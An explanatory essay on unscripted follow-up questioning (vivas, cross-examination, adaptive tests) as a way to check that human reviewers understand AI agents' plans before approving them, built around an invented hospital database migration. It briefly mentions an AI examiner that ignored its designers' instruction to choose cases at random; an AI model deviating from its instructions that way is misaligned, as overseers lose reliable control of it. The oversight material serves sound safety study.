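# Unscripted follow-up questioning as a test of whether someone understands what they approve

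## Live questioning and the problem of approval without understanding

Live questioning tests whether a person understands a subject. An examiner asks a question, listens to the answer, and bases the next question on it. This follow-up question is unscripted if the examiner composes it during the session. People can learn good answers to the questions they expect, but they would have to learn a great many to be ready for every question their own replies might provoke. Oral examinations, thesis defences and cross-examination in court all rely on this difficulty to some degree. A more recent proposal would apply the method to reviewers who must approve or reject plans that AI systems draw up.

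### Three established forms

A viva (short for *viva voce*, "with the living voice") is an examination by live spoken questions. Surgeons in the United States face one at the end of their training. The American Board of Surgery's *General Surgery Certifying Examination* consists of three consecutive 30-minute video sessions, each with two examiners, who are practising surgeons and have never worked with the candidate. Each session covers four cases, so a case gets about seven minutes. The board prepares the cases beforehand, which makes this a structured oral examination, but candidates must explain what they would do, how and why, and must adjust when the imagined patient develops a complication. The examiners who ask the questions also grade each case independently, and the board decides on the combined verdict of all six. Candidates have already passed a multiple-choice examination on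 surgical knowledge, so the oral one tests their thinking and judgement. They must pass it to become board certified, and have up to three attempts in three years. In Stanford Surgery's *Mock Orals* (2026), the chief resident Leon Naar calls the oral examination the scarier of the two, partly because so much depends on what the questioner decides to ask.

A thesis defence is a viva about the candidate's own research. Under the University of Nottingham's *Research Degree Examiners' Handbook* (2025), the examiners, typically one from the university and one from outside, each read the thesis and report on it without consulting the other. They then meet to plan the session. The candidate's supervisor cannot be an examiner and may only observe. The questions must establish whether the research is the candidate's own, whether the candidate understands it, and how well they know the wider field.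 The candidate then leaves the room while the examiners confer, and returns to hear a provisional result: a pass, corrections, resubmission or failure. The doctorate depends on this result, but the conversation may decide less than a nervous candidate expects, since Nottingham reserves outright refusal at the first attempt for extreme circumstances. Aberystwyth University's *Oral Examination* urges examiners not to let the occasion seem "a mere formality", which suggests that it sometimes does.

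In court, a witness first answers questions from the side that called them, and then the other side's lawyer cross-examines them. According to the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *How to cross examine a witness* (2022), the cross-examining lawyer tries to expose weaknesses in the other side's evidence and to get the witness to say things that help the lawyer's own case. Most of the questions are leading, which leaves little room for answers other than yes, no or "I don't know". In the Authority's worked example, a witness claims to have seen a client's blue car. The lawyer gets the witness to agree that it was half past ten at night, that the road was over 20 metres away and that traffic was heavy, then works towards the admission that the car might have been black or dark green. The Authority advises lawyers to think such a sequence through but not to script it, because a script makes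 it harder to respond to the answers.

In American federal courts, a judge or jury, rather than the lawyer asking the questions, decides whether to believe a witness, and the outcome can be a sum of money or a prison sentence. *Rule 611. Mode and Order of Examining Witnesses and Presenting Evidence* puts the judge in charge of the questioning and generally limits cross-examination to the subject of the earlier testimony and the witness's credibility. The Ninth Circuit's *Credibility of Witnesses*, an instruction for jurors, lets them accept all, part or none of a witness's testimony and lists memory, manner, bias and contradicting evidence among the things they may weigh.

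Cross-examination is the least suited to testing understanding. The lawyer wants admissions, can usually anticipate the answer, and is mostly probing whether the witness saw or remembered something correctly. It comes closest to a viva when the witness is an expert. In that case, the Authority adds that the lawyer must know enough of the expert's field to challenge the expert's claims, a condition that applies to examiners generally.

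### Approval without understanding

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps without instructions for each one, can take wrong actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing before release cannot cover every sequence of actions open to such a flexible system, so people have to judge the agent's conduct while it works. In one common arrangement, the system proposes a plan and carries it out once a reviewer approves it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of each action as impossible once agents run long chains of them, and recommends human decisions at chosen points, depending on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Reviewers then make fewer approvals, so each one matters more.

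A signature protects people only if the signer understood the plan. Lumbroso (2026) observes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that someone who understands nothing about an AI system's output can fully satisfy a rule that requires only approval or rejection. Lumbroso thinks much of today's human oversight works this way, with no check for comprehension. A one-word approval can follow careful thought, but the form doesn't show whether it did.

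*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners based on interviews and a survey of 115 people, found that they grant agents permission using rules of thumb about how wide the scope is, how risky the task looks and how familiar it is, rather than fully assessing what the agent is about to do. These findings are self-reported and cover only one profession. Rules of thumb may be sensible for small permissions, but they are less suitable when the action is irreversible.

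Having the AI system explain its plan is not enough either. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation also gives the reviewer sentences to repeat if anyone asks about the plan. Proposals to limit AI systems to plans that people understand have the same problem, because someone still has to check whether people understand a given plan.

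### Why a fixed quiz falls short

People can memorize the answers to a fixed quiz, so a comprehension quiz before the signature may not show that they understand what they are signing. American aviation offers unusually direct evidence of this. Applicants for a private pilot's certificate take a multiple-choice knowledge test run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When Casner, Jones and colleagues studied the test in *FAA Pilot Knowledge Tests* (2004), the FAA drew the 60 questions on each test from a bank of 915 that anyone could read in advance. Applicants took 73 minutes on average, but the fastest finished in two. One flight-planning problem took more than nine minutes on average, but one person answered it in six seconds.

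A student who answers quickly may still understand the material and have memorised the answers as well to save time. So Casner and colleagues recruited 48 student pilots who had taken the official test within the previous three days, and gave each one of two further papers that mixed official questions with altered ones. Shuffling the answer options or lightly rewording the questions made no difference to the scores. But the students scored 87.5% on the published questions and 64.6% on new questions about the same concepts. For example, the published questions on wing flaps were about steeper descents, while the new one was about safe flight at low speed. On practical exercises such as reading a pilot's weather report, replacing the data lowered the average score from 87.9% to 73.8%.

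Three flight instructors had agreed that the new knowledge questions were no harder than the old ones. Casner and colleagues concede that the new questions may still have been harder, and that some students may not have bothered with unfamiliar problems. Either could explain part of the 23-point gap, but together they probably don't explain most of it, given how quickly some applicants finished the official test.

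This is good evidence against quizzes whose questions people know in advance. It is weaker evidence for live questioning, because the questions that caught the student pilots out were also on paper. A live examiner can ask new questions without anyone having to write and guard a secret bank of them, which matters when the plan is new. Aviation uses both written and oral tests. Pilots take an oral examination as part of their practical test, and the FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises applicants to keep their written-test report so that the evaluator can go over their weak areas during the oral. Universities have also been returning to oral examinations since generative AI arrived, as Gecker (2026) reported in *‘You won’t be able to AI your way through an oral exam’*.

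Candidates also rehearse for live examinations. The American Board of Surgery recommends that a colleague question them for two to three hours a week over several months, and Stanford Surgery holds yearly mock examinations for its senior residents. Some of that practice presumably improves their reasoning, but some may only improve how they sound.

### Reliability, validity and test-wiseness

The *Assessment Glossary* of the American National Council on Measurement in Education defines reliability as how consistent a group's scores are across repeated measurements. Specialists usually express it as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose ten trainee surgeons take a viva on Monday and another on Tuesday, with different examiners and different cases. Reliability is close to 1 if they rank in nearly the same order both times, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

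Validity is whether the score reflects what it is meant to measure, in this case understanding. NCME defines it more strictly, as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. A test that is valid for one purpose can therefore be useless for another. High reliability doesn't guarantee validity either. If all the examiners on both days favour candidates with confident voices, their marks will agree very well but will still be a poor guide to who understands surgery.

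Test-wiseness is one way people can answer questions correctly without understanding the subject. *Exploring sensitive topics in assessment research through vignette-based interviewing* (Western, Hislop and Hope, 2026) describes it as the capacity to improve one's chances through strategies that exploit a test's format and need not involve knowledge of the subject. One example is choosing the longest option in a multiple-choice question. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* (Al-Faris, Alorainy and colleagues, 2010) explains that this often works because teachers take more trouble over the correct answer and add detail and caveats to it.

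Test-wiseness can also help people in examinations with a live assessor. Western and colleagues wrote short fictional scenarios to prompt discussion of test-wiseness in clinical examinations. In one, a medical student knows that a treatment taught by a certain professor is out of date, finds that professor assessing the examination, recites the outdated treatment and scores "excellent". A reviewer who had worked out what a particular examiner likes to hear could pass in much the same way.

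### An invented case: the hospital database

The following case is invented. A hospital keeps its drug orders in a database and wants to move the ordering system to a new one. An AI system proposes a plan in three stages:

1. Copy the data to the new database.
2. Freeze orders for 15 minutes and switch over.
3. Delete the old database.

The hospital can go back to the old database only until the deletion. A reviewer on the hospital's staff has to approve or reject the plan.

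The plan has a weakness that nobody has noticed. Ward staff enter orders on handheld devices, which sometimes lose their connection. A handheld that is offline during the freeze stores its orders and later sends them to the old database, when the rest of the hospital is already using the new one. A patient's drug order may then go unseen, and once the old database is gone, late orders can't be delivered at all.

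A reviewer could know this plan by heart and miss the problem. They could correctly say that the freeze lasts fifteen minutes and that it is too late to go back once the deletion happens, but both answers are in the plan, where anyone, including someone writing a quiz, could find them. The error is at a lower level, in the assumption that a freeze stops every order. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error.

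An examiner might expose a gap in the reviewer's understanding by asking follow-up questions. If the reviewer says that no orders can go astray because nobody can place one during the freeze, the examiner can ask about a nurse whose handheld has no signal. But an examiner who knows nothing about the handhelds might well not think to ask this, and pass the reviewer. The questioning also has to come before the deletion, since asking a person after an irreversible step is, in the words of *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, "notification rather than control".

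Whether the hospital should rely on such questioning depends on the answers to four questions:

- Does it catch a reviewer who has only rehearsed what to say about the plan?
- How repeatable is the result, if the same reviewer faces other questions on another day?
- How much of the result depends on the examiner, including what the examiner happens to know?
- Can the hospital use it often, if plans like this one arrive every week or every hour?

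## How understanding differs from rehearsed answers

A reviewer who understands the hospital's plan can explain it in their own words, draw consequences from it, and say what would change if one of its details changed. A reviewer with only rehearsed understanding has learned what to say about the plan. They may answer every expected question just as well, but they can't reason about the plan when the questions change. Alan Turing called this kind of learning "parrot fashion".

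Both reviewers know that the freeze lasts 15 minutes. Suppose an examiner asks what would happen if copying the data took all night. Ward staff would keep ordering drugs, so the copy would be out of date by morning and the hospital would need a way to transfer the night's orders. The plan doesn't contain this answer, so a reviewer has to work it out from an understanding of what the copy is for.

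Not knowing a fact is different from not understanding the plan. A reviewer who has never heard of the handheld devices won't foresee the trouble with them, however well they understand the rest. But the examiner can mention that offline handhelds store orders, and see how the reviewer responds. Someone who understands the plan will probably soon ask which database receives those orders, while someone who has rehearsed may just repeat that nobody can place an order during the freeze.

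### Understanding as a set of abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills similarly argues that understanding why something is so takes more than correctly believing that one thing is true because of another. The person must grasp the connection well enough to explain it, explain similar cases, and draw the right conclusion on learning that the cause is present. If the AI system tells a reviewer that the deletion comes last because nobody can undo it, the reviewer may know this without understanding why. A reviewer who does understand should also see that the hospital shouldn't scrap the old database's backups on the first day.

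Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, also treats understanding as an ability. A person who understands something knows what depends on what, and can use that knowledge to control, predict or explain it. Ylikoski adopts James Woodward's account, in which an explanation answers a question about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, the plan includes a freeze because without one, staff could place orders during the switch and some might end up in the wrong database. A reviewer who can't imagine what would happen at the hospital without the freeze can't really explain why the plan includes it.

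Understanding also comes in degrees. Roughly, the more of these questions someone can answer, and the more varied the questions, the deeper their understanding. People can understand different parts of the same thing. A nurse may know exactly what a handheld does when it loses its signal but nothing about databases, while an engineer may know the databases but not what the handheld does. So whether a reviewer "understands the plan" has no yes-or-no answer until the hospital decides which questions an approver should be able to answer.

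One objection is that this definition describes the signs of understanding rather than understanding itself. Some philosophers think understanding involves a mental model of the subject, and that the abilities come from this model. If so, two people might give identical answers, one by consulting a model and the other by drawing on a vast stock of memorised replies, and only the first would understand. Ylikoski accepts that a mental model may well be a cause of understanding, but argues that people judge each other's understanding by performance, and would judge whether the model was correct in the same way.

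This account explains well how people attribute understanding, but it doesn't quite settle what understanding is, just as the rash doctors use to diagnose measles is not the disease itself. The objection matters less to the hospital than it first seems to. The hospital would lose little by relying on a reviewer's rehearsed answers if they covered every change anyone could think of, but real reviewers have a limited supply. The practical difficulty is that an examiner hears only a few answers and has to infer from them how the reviewer would do on the questions nobody asked.

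### Why people think they understand

Reviewers' own reports that they understand a plan may be unreliable. In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works in more detail than they really do.

Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. According to Ylikoski, they rated their original knowledge again after each of these stages, the ratings fell strongly,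 and many participants were shocked by their own ignorance. Gaviria and Corredor report that other researchers later calculated an effect size of 0.49 from two of the studies, which means that the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely ratings vary).

The drop was much smaller, or absent, when people rated their knowledge of facts, procedures or stories. So a reviewer may judge quite accurately whether they know how long the freeze lasts, but still overrate their understanding of how it works.

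Later experiments found that people's ratings of their understanding also fall for devices they haven't explained. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings fell from 3.99 to 3.60 for the explained device and from 3.99 to 3.45 for the other five. In a second experiment, some participants typed out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything, and their ratings still fell from 3.56 to 3.37, about half as much as the ratings of people who gave an explanation. So part of the drop comes from answering the same question twice, and part may be a general loss of confidence. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, objects that rating all six devices on one page invites people to compare them, but Wilson's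 own experiment also found a drop for devices that people hadn't explained.

These ratings measure confidence, so a drop in them doesn't show exactly how much anyone understood. A person who rates themselves at six may still know more than one who chooses two. But the evidence suggests that people's initial ratings are too high, so a checkbox confirming that the reviewer understands the plan would add little to the signature.

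Familiarity is probably part of the reason. As Gaviria and Corredor explain, people judge what they know by cues such as how familiar a subject feels and how easily thoughts about it come. They don't search their whole memory first. Reading the plan three times would presumably strengthen both cues, even if the reviewer learned nothing new.

Keil's suggested causes also fit a reviewer fairly well. People confuse what they can see in an object in front of them with what they know, and a reviewer usually has the plan on the screen. They also confuse knowing what a part does with knowing how it does it. Someone who knows that brakes stop a car may feel they understand brakes, and a reviewer may feel the same about a freeze because they know it stops orders. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a related confusion between knowing how to operate a device and knowing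 how its parts work together. A ward manager who places orders every day could easily make that mistake.

Other people's knowledge can have the same effect. Wilson describes an experiment by Sloman and Rabb in which people claimed to understand invented phenomena better after reading that scientists understood them and that the explanation was easy to get. An AI system's apparent mastery of its own plan could plausibly have this effect on reviewers, but that is a separate question.

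### Working programs that their authors couldn't explain

Programming offers a more direct test, because a program can work even when its author doesn't know why. In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (2021), Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen studied an online introductory course for working adults in Finland. Students submitted a short program, software tested it, and they then received a form with two or three questions about their code.

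In an exercise on functions, 27 of the 72 students whose programs passed the tests got at least one question wrong. In a later exercise on loops, 20 of 66 did. Only one of the students with working functions couldn't name the function's two parameters (the values it takes in), which can be copied from the code, but 19 couldn't say where those values came from when the program ran.

The answers were also somewhat related to students' later scores. Among students whose programs worked in the exercise on functions, those who answered correctly earned a median of 98% of the available points in the next four chapters, compared with 50% for those who gave a wrong answer. After the exercise on loops, the medians were 86% and 71%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Students with more programming experience also answered better, which might explain some of the gap.

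Lehtinen and colleagues caution that a wrong answer may not mean a student didn't understand the code. Many of the students weren't native English speakers, so some wrong answers could have come from clumsy wording. One student wrote that "event listeners are activated" when a page opens, which might mean that the browser sets them up (correct) or that it runs them (incorrect). The form accepted any answer and students got almost no credit for a good one, so some may not have tried very hard. The third of students who failed to explain their code on that occasion may therefore include some who could have explained it.

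These students were supposed to have written their programs themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied what happens when an AI system can write the program. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without the assistant.

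All 26 developers with the assistant finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second. But the developers with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the quiz, about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that a person supervising an AI system most needs.

The way people used the assistant seemed to matter too. Four developers had it write everything and averaged 39%. Two others also pasted in its code, but then questioned it about what the code did, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own way of working, so the two who scored higher may have done well anyway. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, acknowledges that this part of the analysis does not show a causal link.

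Nobody had seen the questions beforehand, so neither experiment included rehearsal. But both show that a correct result is weak evidence that the person responsible for it understands it. A reviewer has even less basis for understanding than these developers, because the reviewer may not have worked on the plan at all.

### Four difficult reviewers

The definition is easy to apply to ordinary reviewers but harder with the following four, who all work at the invented hospital.

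One reviewer understands the plan but freezes when questioned. Alone at a desk, they would have found the problem with the handhelds in ten minutes, but in front of an examiner they can barely describe the three stages. They still understand the plan, just as a pianist with stage fright can still play the piano, so understanding can't be defined as the ability to answer questions in an interview. The definition needs a condition about circumstances, such as Ylikoski's, which says that understanding allows successful action "in favorable circumstances". This condition is easy to abuse, because anyone who fails can blame the circumstances. There should be some setting in which the reviewer succeeds, so the hospital could let them write their answers, or give them an hour with the plan and a colleague they know. If they do no better there, nerves become a less plausible explanation.

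Another reviewer, wanting only to pass, prepared by working through every "what if" they could think of: a slow copy, a failed switch, a power cut, a ward that never got the message. By the two-hundredth question, they can handle new kinds of question too. This reviewer understands the plan, because the definition concerns what a person can do, not how or why they became able to do it. It would be a mistake to mark them down for preparing. Stored answers don't turn into understanding at any sharp point, and many people, probably including the student pilots Casner and colleagues tested, will have some of both.

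Another reviewer may understand each step but not how the steps combine. They can explain how the copy works, what the freeze does to the ordering screen, and why nobody can reverse the deletion. But they haven't noticed that the deletion is safe only if every order has reached the new database, which depends on the freeze having stopped every order. The hospital wants a decision on the whole plan, so understanding each step separately isn't enough. An examiner who asked about one step at a time would probably pass this reviewer, so some questions have to connect the steps, such as what must be true at the end of the freeze for the deletion to be safe.

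The last reviewer understands all of this but approves the plan carelessly. They know how the handhelds behave and could have predicted the lost orders, but they signed late on a Friday without thinking it through. They still count as understanding the plan, because people can have an ability and fail to use it, as when a good driver looks at a phone. They would also do well under questioning. The hospital needs reviewers to be careful as well as to understand, and has to ensure that care by other means, such as giving them enough time.

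### Authorship, honesty and fluency

Examiners can also mistake authorship for understanding. In a thesis defence, the same questions often test both, but a person can have one without the other. Some of the Finnish students had presumably written code that they couldn't explain, while the two developers who questioned the assistant scored well on a quiz about a library even though it had written their code for that library. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an examination system at Bar-Ilan University that assesses authorship and understanding separately, so that a nervous student isn't taken for an impostor. Authorship doesn't matter for the hospital's reviewer, because everyone knows that the AI system wrote the plan.

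Honesty is also separate from understanding. A reviewer who says "I have no idea what the handhelds do" is honest about a gap in their knowledge. A reviewer under the illusion of explanatory depth is also honest, but overestimates how well they understand the plan. Someone who understands the plan perfectly may lie about having checked it, or approve it because a supplier has paid them to. Contradictions in a reviewer's answers don't prove that the reviewer is lying, since they may also come from confusion or from the reviewer changing their mind after a good question.

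Fluency is perhaps the easiest of the three to mistake for understanding, because the examiner hears it first. A reviewer who speaks smoothly about "data integrity during the transition window" may have nothing to add when asked which data. Another might say, with long pauses and in their third language, that the little machine keeps the order and later sends it to the wrong place. The second answer is much better because it identifies the fault. If poor wording leaves the examiner unsure, the reviewer could draw an order's route from the ward to the database.

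## Unscripted, adaptive and unpredictable questions

A follow-up question is adaptive, because the examiner chooses it in the light of earlier answers. It is usually unscripted too. But neither property makes it unpredictable, which means that the person questioned couldn't have foreseen it and prepared for it. Each of these properties can occur without the other two:

| Method of questioning | Unscripted | Adaptive | Unpredictable |
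|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-adaptive test from a bank that people have seen | No | Yes | No |
| Examiner who asks every candidate the same favourites | Yes | No | No |
| Random draw from a large secret bank | No | No | Yes |
| Good follow-up questions about a new plan | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

An examiner's favourite questions count as unscripted because nobody wrote them down and the examiner words them differently each time. But a candidate who has talked to last year's candidates still knows to expect them.

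A question is unpredictable if the person answering couldn't have prepared for it, whether or not it was chosen at random. Applicants for the pilot's certificate didn't know which questions they would get, but they could prepare for the whole published bank. Casner and colleagues wrote new questions that were the same for every student with the same test paper, and students still struggled with them. A question can also be predictable without being leaked. The hospital's reviewer, for example, can guess that someone will ask how long the freeze lasts.

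### How a computer-adaptive test works

A computer-adaptive test matches the difficulty of its questions to the person taking it. The software estimates the person's ability from the answers so far, picks a question from a bank, checks the answer and updates the estimate. It repeats these steps until it reaches a stopping point, such as a set number of questions. In *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905 and report that adaptive tests need fewer questions than fixed ones for the same accuracy.

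The simplest version uses the Rasch model, which puts people's ability and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. If a person has ability $\theta$ and a question has difficulty $b$, the chance of a right answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With an ability one point above the difficulty the chance is 73%, two points above it is 88%, and two points below it is 12%.

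The most informative question is one that the person has an even chance of getting right. Suppose the software has to determine whether someone's ability is 0 or 1. On a very easy question, with a difficulty of −3, they would have a 95% chance of answering correctly if their ability is 0 and a 98% chance if it is 1, so a right answer barely helps to distinguish the two. On a question with a difficulty of 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so the answer is much better evidence.

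Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which in the Rasch model is $P(1 - P)$. It peaks at 0.25 when $P$ is one half, and falls to about 0.1 when the chance of a right answer is 88% or 12%. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) proves that under the Rasch model, always choosing the question with the most information at the current estimate of the person's ability is as efficient as possible over a long test. When guessing alone gives a one-in-four chance of a right answer, the most informative question is one the person has about a 68% chance of getting right.

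In an invented example with three questions, the software starts from the assumption that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After each answer, it calculates the ability that best fits both this assumption and the answers so far.

1. The estimate starts at 0, so the software asks a question with a difficulty of 0. The person gets it right, and the estimate rises to 0.4.
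2. The next question has a difficulty of 0.4. The person gets this right too, and the estimate rises to about 0.7.
3. The next has a difficulty of 0.7. The person gets it wrong, and the estimate falls back to about 0.4.

The software saved time by never asking this person questions that were far too easy or far too hard. But it used only whether each answer was right or wrong, while a human examiner can also respond to what the person said.

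### Why adaptive questions can be predictable

An adaptive test starts with the same estimate of everyone's ability. If the software always picks the most informative question, everyone gets the same first question, then one of two second questions, depending on whether they got the first right. Su, Choe and Chang (2025), in *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing*, found that across 100 simulated sessions with people of similar ability, five-question tests used only eight of the 120 questions in the bank. Tests with 20 questions used only 25. They warn that people can memorise and share such a small set and then score well without having the ability being tested.

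The remedy is to choose questions partly at random. *Computerized adaptive testing* (2010) describes a simple way to do this, by drawing from the ten most informative questions. Su and colleagues let the software draw from the whole bank, but gave better odds to the questions that should leave the least uncertainty about the person. On a 50-question scale about time management, ten-question tests then used the entire bank across the simulated sessions, and the error in the scores was 0.95 with either method. The simulations show that a test can become much less predictable with almost no loss of accuracy. They don't show how much cheating this would prevent, because they used questionnaires about personality and attitudes, in which nobody needs to cheat.

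### What examiners ask when they can ask anything

Human examiners can be predictable too. *Questions in doctoral vivas* (Trafford, 2003) drew on records of vivas that Trafford had attended since 1998 as chair, examiner or supervisor. The examiners' questions followed discernible patterns, and the same generic questions came up in different disciplines. An AI examiner isn't necessarily less predictable. One was told by its designers to pick cases at random but chose the same case in six of seven sessions.

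Studies of medical oral examinations have found that examiners with a lot of freedom ask mostly low-level questions. Sabqat, Ain and Khan (2026), in *Validity and Reliability of SCOPE (Structured Comprehensive Oral Problem-based Examination)*, write that about two thirds of the questions in unstructured vivas test simple recall. Thiessen, Fischer and Huwendiek (2019), in *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, attribute this figure to a 1985 paper by Jayawickramarajah. Davis and Karunathilake (2005), in *The place of the oral examination in today's assessment systems*, cite two studies from 1966 with similar findings, so the pattern does not rest on the 1985 paper alone. In one of them, McGuire concluded that American specialty examinations measured a candidate's ability to "recall isolated fragments of knowledge rapidly and under stress".

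The best recent count comes from the University of Ulm in Germany, where examiners in the final medical licensing examination may ask about any discipline. For *Visions and reality* (2017), Huber-Lang, Palmer and colleagues sent trained observers to seven of these examinations, who classified 4,051 questions and tasks that 28 examiners set for 26 students. About 70% tested pure knowledge, and less than 15% required analysis or interpretation. Problem-solving made up less than 10% on the first day and less than 20% on the second. The study covers only one medical school, but its result is close to Jayawickramarajah's.

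The pace at Ulm may be partly responsible. At the bedside, students faced more than one theoretical question a minute, which must have left little time to follow up on answers. Recall questions are also quick to invent and easy to mark. Huber-Lang and colleagues think the most likely cause is that examiners haven't learned to test anything else, and they recommend training.

Writing the questions down beforehand doesn't solve the problem by itself. Alam and Begum (2015), in *Evaluation of structured oral examination format*, observed structured vivas in forensic medicine at nine examination centres in Dhaka. Candidates drew written questions from a box, and examiners added some of their own on the spot. The curriculum called for 50–60% recall questions, but the observers classified 97% of about 2,500 questions as recall. The examiners themselves complained that repeated use of the same questions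 lowered the quality of the examination. (Whether fixed questions make marks more repeatable is a separate matter.)

These counts show that examiners who are free to probe a candidate's reasoning often don't, and that a candidate with a good memory can answer most of what they ask instead. The counts don't directly measure how often candidates predicted the questions, because some recall questions, such as who made the hospital's old database, may surprise everyone.

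### How questions leak

Students may learn an unpredictable question from others who were examined earlier the same day. *Enhancing medical assessment strategies* describes vivas in which each examiner had ten question cards face down on the table and each student drew one. If the examiner puts every card back, the first ten students will see between six and seven of the ten cards on average. If they all tell the waiting students what they saw, the draw will still be random, but the questions will be much easier to predict.

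Teachers at the University of Greifswald in Germany suspected that earlier students were telling later ones about a three-day practical examination, in which medical students questioned and examined actors playing patients. According to Spanke, Raus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and objectivity of a multiple scenario objective structured clinical examination*, many of the later students worked faster and jumped to conclusions from facts they hadn't elicited from the patient. The teachers also found blogs in which students who had finished gave hints to others.

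Leaks don't always help much. *Order effects in high stakes undergraduate examinations* (Burt, Abel and colleagues, 2016) analysed 2,331 practical examinations taken by Cambridge medical students over five years. The tasks stayed the same on successive days and nobody kept early and late candidates apart, yet later candidates were not consistently more likely to pass. In paediatrics the second day's average was 1.8 percentage points higher, but the other two examinations showed no such difference. Since 97% of candidates passed, the study could easily have missed a small effect on pass rates. Burt and colleagues also cite an experiment in which students did about 7% better after researchers leaked the marking checklists to them or coached them for half of the tasks.

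These results are compatible. Learning the day before that a patient will have chest pain doesn't teach anyone how to examine a chest, whereas a marking checklist is close to a list of answers. Leaks probably damage a test most when people can simply repeat the answer, as with the published questions in the pilots' test.

One response is to keep replacing the questions, and Sabqat and colleagues say that sets of viva questions need to be updated daily when an examination lasts several days. Greifswald used a method that takes less work. It announced the five complaints four weeks ahead, but gave each complaint two or three possible causes and chose among them at random for each student. A patient with chest pain might have a heart problem, acid reflux or a sore chest wall, so a student who had heard about all three still had to find out which one this patient had. Spanke and colleagues had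 the impression that students took fuller histories and rushed less after the change, though they didn't measure this.

The same idea works when examiners compose the questions. In the viva that Sabqat and colleagues designed, examiners choose topics from fixed lists but invent the problems themselves. Students can prepare for the topics, which is presumably what their teachers want, but they can't prepare answers because the examiners haven't written the problems yet.

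### Three questions about the hospital plan

The hospital's examiner could open with "Why are orders frozen?" Any reviewer should expect this question, and the plan more or less supplies the answer, so a reviewer who has only rehearsed will do well. The question is still useful because it commits the reviewer to a claim, in this case that no order can go astray during the switch.

The examiner then mentions that handhelds store orders when they have no signal, and asks, "What happens to an order from a handheld that was offline?" Such an order is a counterexample to the claim the reviewer has just made. The plan doesn't mention handhelds, so the reviewer has to trace the order's route to the old database, where nobody will see it.

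A reviewer who gets this right might still approve the plan, trusting that somebody would notice a missing order. So the examiner asks, "Which step would show you that?" The right answer is that none would. The copying is already over, the freeze includes no check on the handhelds, and the deletion destroys the database that holds the stray order. A reviewer who is bluffing may name a step anyway. One who sees the problem can say what the plan lacks, such as waiting until every handheld has reconnected and then comparing the two databases.

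The examiner could ask "Which step would show you that?" about almost any plan, and reviewers would soon learn to expect it. Knowing the wording in advance would help them little, because "that" refers to whatever problem they have just described, and they would still have to work out the answer. A different answer could also have led to a different question. If the reviewer had said that the freeze gives the copy time to finish, the examiner might have asked about orders that staff placed after the copying began.

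If a colleague had written all three questions the night before, a reviewer who hadn't seen them would find them just as hard. Rehearsal fails because the reviewer doesn't know the questions, whether or not they are scripted. Composing them on the spot still helps, because there is no written copy to leak.

An examiner who ignored the reviewer's answers and worked through a long secret list of questions about handhelds, power cuts, slow copies and other possible failures would probably expose the same gap eventually. Listening to the answers let the examiner find it in three questions, so adaptation mainly saves time, as it does in a computer-adaptive test.

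But if the reviewer had heard beforehand that the examiner always asks about offline handhelds, a friend could have supplied the answer in a sentence. Unpredictable questions defeat rehearsal, provided they also require reasoning. A surprise question about the old database's version number would catch out people who understand the plan.

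## The argument that follow-up questions defeat memorised answers

Alan Turing thought that vivas, or oral exams, could already distinguish understanding from recitation. His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) proposed a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that people settle similar doubts about each other by asking questions. He pointed out that the game without the human rival is a viva, which examiners use to find out whether someone really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

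Turing then imagined a viva for a machine whose sonnet begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner gets it to agree that Mr Pickwick, Dickens's cheerful old gentleman, reminds it of Christmas. Christmas is a winter's day, the examiner points out, and Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

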